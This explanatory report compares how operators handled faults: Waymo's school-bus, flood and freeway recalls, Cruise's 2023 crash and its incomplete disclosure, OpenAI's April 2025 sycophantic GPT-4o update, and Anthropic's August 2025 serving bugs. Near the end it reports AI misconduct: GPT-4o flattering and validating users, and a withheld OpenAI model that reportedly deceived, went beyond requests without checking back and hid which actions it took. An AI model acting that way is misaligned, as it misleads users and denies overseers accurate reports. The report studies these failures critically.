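In December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). District police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the apparent aim was to help the cars recognise and respond to the buses' signals. The recall report describes a different problem, in which cars that were already stopping for a bus drove on because their software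 determined that they were in the way. Different models of bus may carry their lights and stop arms in different places, so data from several manufacturers could help with recognition. A parking lot is less useful for testing what a car does in traffic.

### Passes after the hotfix

Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, a district spokesperson told CBS News. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. Another pass followed on 14 January.

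That makes about six passes in the eight weeks after the roll-out, or 0.7 a week, roughly half the earlier rate. But schools close at Thanksgiving and over the winter holidays. If they were closed for three of those weeks, the rate was about 1.1 per school week. At the old rate of 1.5, we would expect about eight passes in five school weeks, and chance alone would produce six or fewer nearly a third of the time. The hotfix clearly didn't end the passes, but we therefore can't tell from Austin's counts whether it reduced them.

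The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary findings on the 12 January incident, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe a failure very different from the one in the recall report.

An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided street. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the cars. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

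The car had stopped correctly and sent a request for help, but the assistant's answer was wrong. This pass would have happened even if the hotfix had worked as intended. Preventing it would require changing the assistants' training, what they see on their screens, or the software, which could keep the car stopped until the car itself detects that the signals are off. A monitor that counted only total passes would combine this failure with the one from August, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the hotfix had failed.

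The NTSB's investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. It later began looking into another pass of a stopped school bus, on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Human drivers as the standard

Waymo's main argument for staying on the road is that its cars are safer than human drivers. It reports 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. If those figures hold during school hours, and passengers who can't get a Waymo take a car with a human driver instead, a pause could cause more injuries than it prevents.

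Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year in the US, according to Education Week. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August, compared with 19 to Waymo, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

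The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. Waymo's 19 citations are about 0.3% of the total. Its citation rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be about a third of the human rate if its cars accounted for 1% of all such encounters in Austin, but about three times the human rate if they accounted for 0.1%.

The crash figures don't settle the matter either, because they cover all driving, and encounters with school buses are a tiny part of it. Waymo says that none of the passes led to a collision and that the cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working. The working sensors are a good reason to expect a low risk, but the lack of collisions is weak evidence. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 12% per pass. The Independent reported that children were visible in 7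 of 22 videos from Austin.

The district's police also objected to the comparison, because about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus don't get a second ticket, while Waymo kept getting them. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune, "The Waymos were not learning."

This is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet does the driving of many people and will collect more tickets than one person even if each car drives better. But if Waymo's software makes one car pass a stopped school bus, every car with that software is likely to do the same in the same situation, while one person's mistake is little evidence of what the next driver will do. Waymo also knows about the fault and can correct or avoid it across the fleet with a single decision.

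A good average record is therefore a strong reason not to withdraw the whole service, but a much weaker reason to leave a known fault alone when a narrow restriction could avoid it. The restriction Austin wanted was not very narrow, so whether Waymo should have accepted it depends on how dangerous the passes were and how people would have travelled instead. Waymo's own Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but didn't treat that standard as sufficient and decided on a recall.

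### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In its filing, NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

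A majority after the fix doesn't mean that the fix made no difference. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA may have been collecting later incidents for much longer. Publicity also makes people more likely to look for incidents and report them. The useful measure is the number of passes per encounter with a stopped bus, as in this invented example:

| Software version | Passes | Encounters with a stopped bus | Passes per 10,000 encounters |
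|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 4 | 20,000 | 2 |
| August release | 20 | 20,000 | 10 |
| After the hotfix | 36 | 90,000 | 4 |

Here the hotfix has cut the rate of passes by 60%, even though 60% of all passes come after it. The rate is still twice what it was before the August release, so something else must also be wrong. Raw counts would not show that the rate fell or that it is still elevated.

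In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, the missing denominator for a failure rate. It also asked for the cause of each incident, the software version, and any role remote assistants had played. With those answers, NHTSA could calculate a separate rate for each version and each cause, and see whether the kind of pass described in the recall report had stopped while other kinds continued.

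Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If this is complete, it is better evidence of improvement than the counts from the previous winter. Even if Waymo's cars had illegally passed only one stopped bus per school week, Austin's cameras should have recorded many more passes by November. But the statement covers only passes that led to a citation, and many districts may not have cameras on every bus. Waymo credits "significant improvements to vehicle behavior" without naming them, so the drop may have little to do with the November 2025 hotfix.

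If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars met one stopped school bus per school day, the fleet would have 30,000 encounters in two weeks, enough for a proper test. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters without a pass would put the rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Counting correctly would be harder, because a car that doesn't recognise a stopped school bus may record neither the encounter nor the pass. Waymo's logs could therefore miss many passes in the situations its cars handle worst. Comparing the logs with footage from the buses' own cameras would show how many passes were missing.

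## Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeways: restricting, resuming and restricting again

Waymo had already installed a correction when it filed its recall over school buses. In spring 2026 it had no correction ready for two other faults, so it first kept its cars away from the places where they had failed. One fault involved flooded roads, and Waymo restricted its cars the same day. The other involved freeway lanes closed for construction, and led Waymo to restrict freeway driving three times in seven months.

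### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, because of a defect, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads. A car that drives into deep water can lose control.

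The car had recognised the hazard but responded badly, so a test of flood detection alone would not have revealed the problem.

That day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the times and places in which they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 6 May while it was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) still cited the flood recall as a precedent for fixing a fault by keeping cars off certain roads.

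This kind of restriction suits floods fairly well, because rain forecasts and a map of low-lying roads can predict many of them. But it can't help when a water main bursts on a dry day, and it takes cars away in heavy rain, when people probably want a taxi most.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Problems began five months later.

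| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving until new measures are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, and Waymo pauses freeway service |
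| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which Waymo files on 17 June |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume for passengers, in Phoenix first |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
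| 17 November | News outlets report that Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The April measures probably failed because the next incidents were of a different type. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs for planned closures. Waymo then improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures and their response to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the Bay Area, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures might have kept a car off a closed ramp, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a car that swerves into a coned-off lane to avoid something else.

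A passenger's account of one such incident spread widely in May. He wrote that his car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

The June software addressed both explanations. It was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one, which limits the harm if the other changes fail. Waymo also added measures for planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

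Waymo's amended report to NHTSA gives 25 June as the date it returned to freeways, 37 days after the halt, but passengers couldn't ride on them again until late July, about ten weeks after the halt. Waymo may have driven without passengers in between, though the report doesn't explain the gap.

### The entries in autumn

There were 13 reported events in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. The June software may still have made a difference, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and was driving on freeways in more areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Miami and Austin in addition to the original three. Nobody outside Waymo can work out a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed.

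The events are also far from independent, since all 13 of the spring events fell on three days. Every car runs the same software, so if the seven cars on 18 May met the same confusing row of cones, those events amount to roughly one discovery about it. So when one car enters a closed lane, an operator that notices within minutes can avoid repeats by sending the rest of the fleet around that stretch of road, even before it knows the cause.

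The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, responded to two incidents in particular. In the first, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car seemed to try to get past a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it.

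The DMV dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, while the recall lists three events on 9 November. If both dates are right, the Burlingame entries belong to the earlier group of eight, and three more cars entered closed lanes after the traffic break. Otherwise the two accounts may describe the same three cars.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency noted that workers are present in the zones and that Waymo's cars had kept entering them after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. It took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority, but kept driving on ordinary streets.

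Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covered closed freeway lanes (recall 26E086), and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other covered intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished installing the update for it on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer.

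### Why the vehicle counts differ

News reports give different sizes for these recalls because the recalls cover different groups of cars at different dates. The sizes are counts of driving systems, one per car.

| Recall | Systems | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Floods, 26E026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation, up to 20 April |
| Freeway construction zones, 26E035 | 3,871 | Fifth generation only, up to 19 May |
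| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation, November |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation, November |

The June recall left out the sixth generation because those cars couldn't yet drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The June recall is still larger than the flood recall, which covered both generations, because Waymo added at least 80 fifth-generation systems in the month between the two cut-off dates. The November figure, from Rivers, appears to cover the entire fleet.

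### The case against quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June about the freeway recall, safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that the floods, school buses and construction zones all follow one pattern: Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating, and then had further incidents. He thinks a company with safety as its top priority would have started an urgent review on 11 April, after the first car entered a closure, instead of waiting until five more had done so. He warns other companies that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice", because nobody can track every hazard in real time.

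Koopman also asks why the quick fixes weren't recalls from the start, and whether Waymo reports them to NHTSA. Waymo may have made other quick fixes that failed without attracting attention. He notes that each recall came only after prominent news stories, but admits this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls.

Waymo described the same weeks differently in its public statements. In June it said that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and "proactively notified state and federal regulators", according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It told Motor1 that construction zones were "an area of improvement", as reported in *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. In November it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt.

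Koopman's argument fits the freeways much better than the floods. Waymo's flood report lists one event, followed by a restriction the same day and a decision to recall four days later. Koopman doesn't list the later flood incidents he has in mind. He also chose his three examples because the fixes had failed. Quick fixes that worked would rarely make the news, so the examples can't show how often such fixes fail.

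However, the autumn events make the problem look worse than he described. The June remedy wasn't especially quick. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for five weeks, rewrote part of the software and filed a recall, but cars still entered closed lanes. Taking longer over a fix doesn't guarantee that it works, particularly when the failure is too rare for ordinary testing to show whether it's gone.

### Pausing against continuing, as a calculation

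Koopman and Waymo disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable while engineers look for a fix. The choice depends on the expected harm of each option. For each million miles, the operator should continue if

a + λp < b + v.

Here a is the harm from the system's ordinary driving, λ is the number of failures of the kind in question, and p is the average harm per failure. On the other side, b is the harm from whatever people use instead, and v is the value of the service they lose, in the same units as the harm. The number of miles driven multiplies both sides, so it affects how much is at stake but not which side is larger.

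In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi company's cars drive 4 million miles a week on streets and 1 million on freeways. Not counting closures, they cause 0.2 serious injuries per million street miles and 0.1 per million freeway miles, compared with 1.0 and 0.5 for human drivers. Twice a week, one of its cars enters a closed freeway lane, and each entry has a 20% chance of seriously injuring someone.

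If the company leaves the freeways, its driverless cars cover 70% of the freeway miles on streets instead, and human drivers cover the other 30% on the freeway. If the whole fleet stops, human drivers take over every mile. The company could also stop driving on freeways only at night, when it drives 20% of its freeway miles but has 90% of its entries. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries per week.

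| Option (invented figures) | Company's ordinary driving | Closed lanes | Replacement trips | Total | Service lost, miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue everywhere | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Leave freeways at night | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 60,000 |
| Leave freeways entirely | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 300,000 |
| Stop the whole fleet | 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5 million |

Stopping all service is by far the worst option here, because it replaces 4 million miles of fairly safe driving to prevent a fault that occurs only on freeways. A partial pause removes the dangerous miles and keeps most of the others. Many passengers will also accept a slower ride on ordinary streets, so their trips stay in the safer cars.

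The night restriction looks best, but only if the company is right about when the failures happen. If only 40% of entries happen at night, the total rises from 0.98 to 1.18, and leaving the freeways entirely is better. Waymo had a similar experience in April and May. It aimed its measures at planned closures, and the next cars entered closed lanes in another way. A company that doesn't understand the cause of a fault should therefore start with a wider restriction and narrow it later.

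Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter. These averages cover all driving, so, as with the school buses, they are weaker evidence about any one part of it, such as freeways, where passengers had been riding for only about a year.

The formula also adds up harms to different people. Passengers get most of the benefit of a fast ride, while construction workers bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. Someone who thinks the company shouldn't impose that risk on workers can give their injuries more weight, or set a limit on the risk that applies no matter how much convenience is lost. The DMV's emphasis on workers suggests that it put their safety ahead of the fleet's average record.

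### Uncertainty and the chance to learn

If the company in the example ignores the value of lost service, it should leave the freeways when the chance of a serious injury per entry is above 9.5%. If it instead values 1 million miles of freeway service as much as preventing 0.1 serious injuries, the 300,000 miles it would lose are worth 0.03 injuries, and the threshold rises to 11%.

Real operators don't know this chance. Waymo's filings and statements describe 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones in 2026, with no collisions or injuries. By the rule of three, the collision risk could be as high as 12.5% per entry, and the true limit is higher because the entries came in clusters. So 24 entries without a collision are too few to show whether the risk is above or below 9.5%. The invented rates for ordinary driving could easily be wrong too.

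Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pause. Suppose the company thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk per entry is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 20%. The average is 6.5%, which is below the limit, so if the company could never learn more, it should stay on the freeways. But if it can find out which figure is right, it can use that to decide whether to drive on freeways for the rest of the year. The next table compares some plans over 52 weeks.

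| Plan (invented figures) | Expected serious injuries in a year |
|---|---|
| Stay on freeways all year | 53.6 |
| Stay off freeways all year | 56.7 |
| Leave for 4 weeks, learn the risk, then choose | 51.3 |
| Stay, learn the risk after 12 weeks, then choose | 51.5 |
| Stay, learn the risk after 4 weeks, then choose | 51.0 |

A temporary pause is better than either permanent choice, even though pausing does slightly more harm than continuing in an average week. It is worthwhile only if the company learns faster with the service stopped; otherwise, engineers should investigate while it runs. The differences are small, and other invented figures would change the ranking.

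A pause can speed up learning because engineers can study the failures without having to deal with new ones. The company can also send cars onto the freeway with trained people at the wheel, as Waymo continued to do in November. Those cars encounter real cones and closed lanes, but a person can take over before the car reaches the workers. A company that halted all its driving would lose this source of information.

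The calculation leaves out repairs, which are often the main reason for a pause. If the risk per entry is 20%, leaving the freeways prevents about 0.21 serious injuries a week, so a five-week pause for repairs prevents about one. If there is no prospect of a repair and nothing to learn, a pause is effectively a withdrawal.

### Conditions for resuming

Waymo's conditions for ending its restrictions depended mostly on completing its own work. In April, freeway driving was to resume once new operational measures were in place, and in May once engineers had identified and addressed the root causes. Engineers could meet both conditions in good faith even if their fix didn't work.

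California's condition is closer to a test of results. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. The published accounts do not give a number for "reliably", so it is unclear how much evidence would be enough.

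A numerical condition is easy to write in principle. Suppose (again with invented figures) that cars used to enter one in every 5,000 closed lanes they passed. By the rule of three, 15,000 supervised passes without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. If 100 test cars each pass ten closures a night, this takes 15 nights. The cars would need to visit many different sites for the passes to count as independent tests. The company should also count every time the supervising driver takes over near a closure, since some of those cars would otherwise have entered the lane.

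Engineers can also replay recordings of the cars approaching the closures they got wrong. The new software has to handle all of them, but passing this check shows only that it can handle closures the company already knows about.

Even a careful staged return might not have caught the autumn problem. Waymo brought passengers back city by city from late July, and the November recall's list of events begins on 1 October. If there were no earlier entries, a two-month trial stage would have ended without one. Waymo therefore needs a condition for stopping again as well as one for starting. For example, any entry could close that road to the fleet within minutes, and a second entry elsewhere within a month could end freeway driving. Such a rule would probably have stopped Waymo sooner in the autumn, when it had eight events over more than five weeks before the three on 9 November.

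### Cruise, where the whole fleet stopped

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much worse outcome. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

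The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city. A California State Assembly document records that Cruise lost its permits both for public service and for testing without a person at the wheel.

The DMV's grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed it the day after the crash stopped at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. The firm found that poor internet connections had interfered with the playback in some meetings with officials, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed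 out the dragging.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

The fault was fairly simple to fix. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. If the regulators had been concerned only with the pulling-over manoeuvre, they might have let the cars return after checking the update.

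Honest disclosure affects whether a regulator chooses a pause or a restriction, because the regulator depends on the operator for most of the figures on how often the cars fail, where, and on which software version. A narrow restriction is safe only if those figures are right. A regulator that no longer trusts them has good reason to assume a higher failure rate, and can't be confident that barring the cars from one kind of road will remove the danger. Stopping all the cars is then easier to defend, even if it is more disruptive.

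The companies differed in more than disclosure. Cruise's car had badly hurt someone, while Waymo reported no injuries from its freeway entries. Cruise also had a worse recent history with the DMV, which had asked it in August 2023 to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. That partial restriction had not prevented the October crash. Waymo, by contrast, kept its permit for ordinary streets, and with it most of its passengers and income.

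Cruise put some cars back on the road in 2024 with people at the wheel, but its driverless service never carried paying passengers again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Losing its permits can't fully explain that decision, but it had left Cruise with more than a year of costs and no driverless fares.

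## ChatGPT in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025: faults that tests missed and users reported

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and removed it within a week. In August 2025, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, began giving some users worse answers, and Anthropic took about a month to find out why. Both companies had tested their changes before release, and both fixed most of the problems by reverting the changes after users complained.

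The causes were different. OpenAI had trained the model in a new way. Anthropic had not changed the model, and the faults were in the software and hardware that run it and deliver its answers, so retraining Claude would have been expensive and would not have fixed them.

### Training the flattering update

The update was to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. OpenAI trains an existing model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

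The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model's sycophancy included praising users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Each change had looked good on its own, but together they could still do harm. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for 15% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.45. A second new signal that gives the same scores as the ratings would have the same result on its own, so testing either signal alone would find nothing wrong. If both are added at 15% each, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8.

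This explanation is OpenAI's "early assessment", and the company published no experiment to confirm it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination but used them mostly to track progress. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users.

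OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH to those from the other candidates, and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

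Those measures were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained it partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should get more of them even if its answers haven't improved. Releasing an update in stages doesn't help if the operator judges each stage by a measure that the update was trained to raise.

OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's less flattering account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI based its decision on good metrics despite its testers' unease.

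### A new instruction, then a rollback

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

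This order was sensible because the new instructions limited the harm quickly, and the rollback then removed what the update had trained into the model.

But the rollback restored the previous version, GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

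A/B tests that compare each version only with the previous one can let this kind of problem build up. If five updates are each slightly more flattering than the last, each may pass. Comparing the newest version with one from a year ago would show the total change.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It isn't possible to tell from these cases how much any one version contributed, but they suggest that April's problem was more serious than four days of excessive compliments.

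### What OpenAI said it would change

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would let some users try new models in an "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

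The clearest evidence on the first promise came in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also tried to hide which actions it had and hadn't taken, according to The Wall Street Journal (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

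In spring 2025, OpenAI mostly just tracked deception, but 17 months later it stopped a launch because of it. This change is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle flattery, because users enjoy flattery and it therefore improves a company's metrics. The hard part in April 2025 was overruling good results because testers felt uneasy, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have done badly in the internal tests.

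OpenAI has also at least partly kept its promise of better offline tests. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a published safety report on the model, OpenAI estimates how often the model produces banned content on a sample resembling real traffic. The replay method that OpenAI described in June 2026 works the same way. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

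There is less evidence about sycophancy tests. The GPT-5 system card reports "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users, ignoring restrictions and misbehaving in realistic work settings, but none headed sycophancy. OpenAI may have moved the tests elsewhere, or it may now consider deception by agents more urgent. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI gives testers' doubts more weight than it used to.

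*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of the models that followed the withheld one, acknowledges that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI released them anyway, so bad behaviour can now stop a launch but doesn't always do so.

GPT-4o itself stayed available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). OpenAI had planned to retire it in August 2025, but some users found its replacement cold and felt they had lost a friend. The sycophancy that made the model risky also made it hard to withdraw.

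### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September.

The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle up to a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and some ordinary short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour,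 on 31 August. Continuous quality tests on the live service might have caught the change, but Anthropic was not running them. It corrected the routing on 4 September. By 16 September it had finished installing the correction on its own platforms and Google's, but had not yet finished on Amazon's.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many users. If 0.8% of conversations start on the wrong server, a user who starts 45 conversations has a 30% chance of being misrouted at least once. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

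The corrupted-output fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The servers occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic does not say what share of requests it affected. The company rolled back the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

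The token-selection fault is the most complicated. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the least likely and draws at random from the rest. The model is too big for one chip, so the software has to rank probabilities that are spread across many chips.

Some steps in the ranking used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 41.02% and 41.09%. The 16-bit format rounds both to the same value, while the 32-bit format ranks the second higher. If two steps rank the tokens differently, the most likely one can drop out. Anthropic had noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and installed a workaround.

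In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, so a test could easily miss the bug.

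Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on 4 September. It again did not report the share of requests affected. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled that back too, which was reasonable because a rollback had few drawbacks and waiting for proof could have done users more harm. It then switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of speed.

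### Why it took a month

OpenAI needed only two days to recognise its problem because the update affected everyone in much the same way and there was one obvious likely cause. Claude's faults affected small, changing groups with different symptoms, and many recent changes could have caused them.

Averages hid these faults, much as the lender's overall accuracy hid the defaults among seasonal workers. Suppose, for example, that Claude answers 80% of test questions correctly on a normal server and 60% on a faulty one, and that users complain about 10 in every 100,000 normal answers and 100 in every 100,000 faulty ones.

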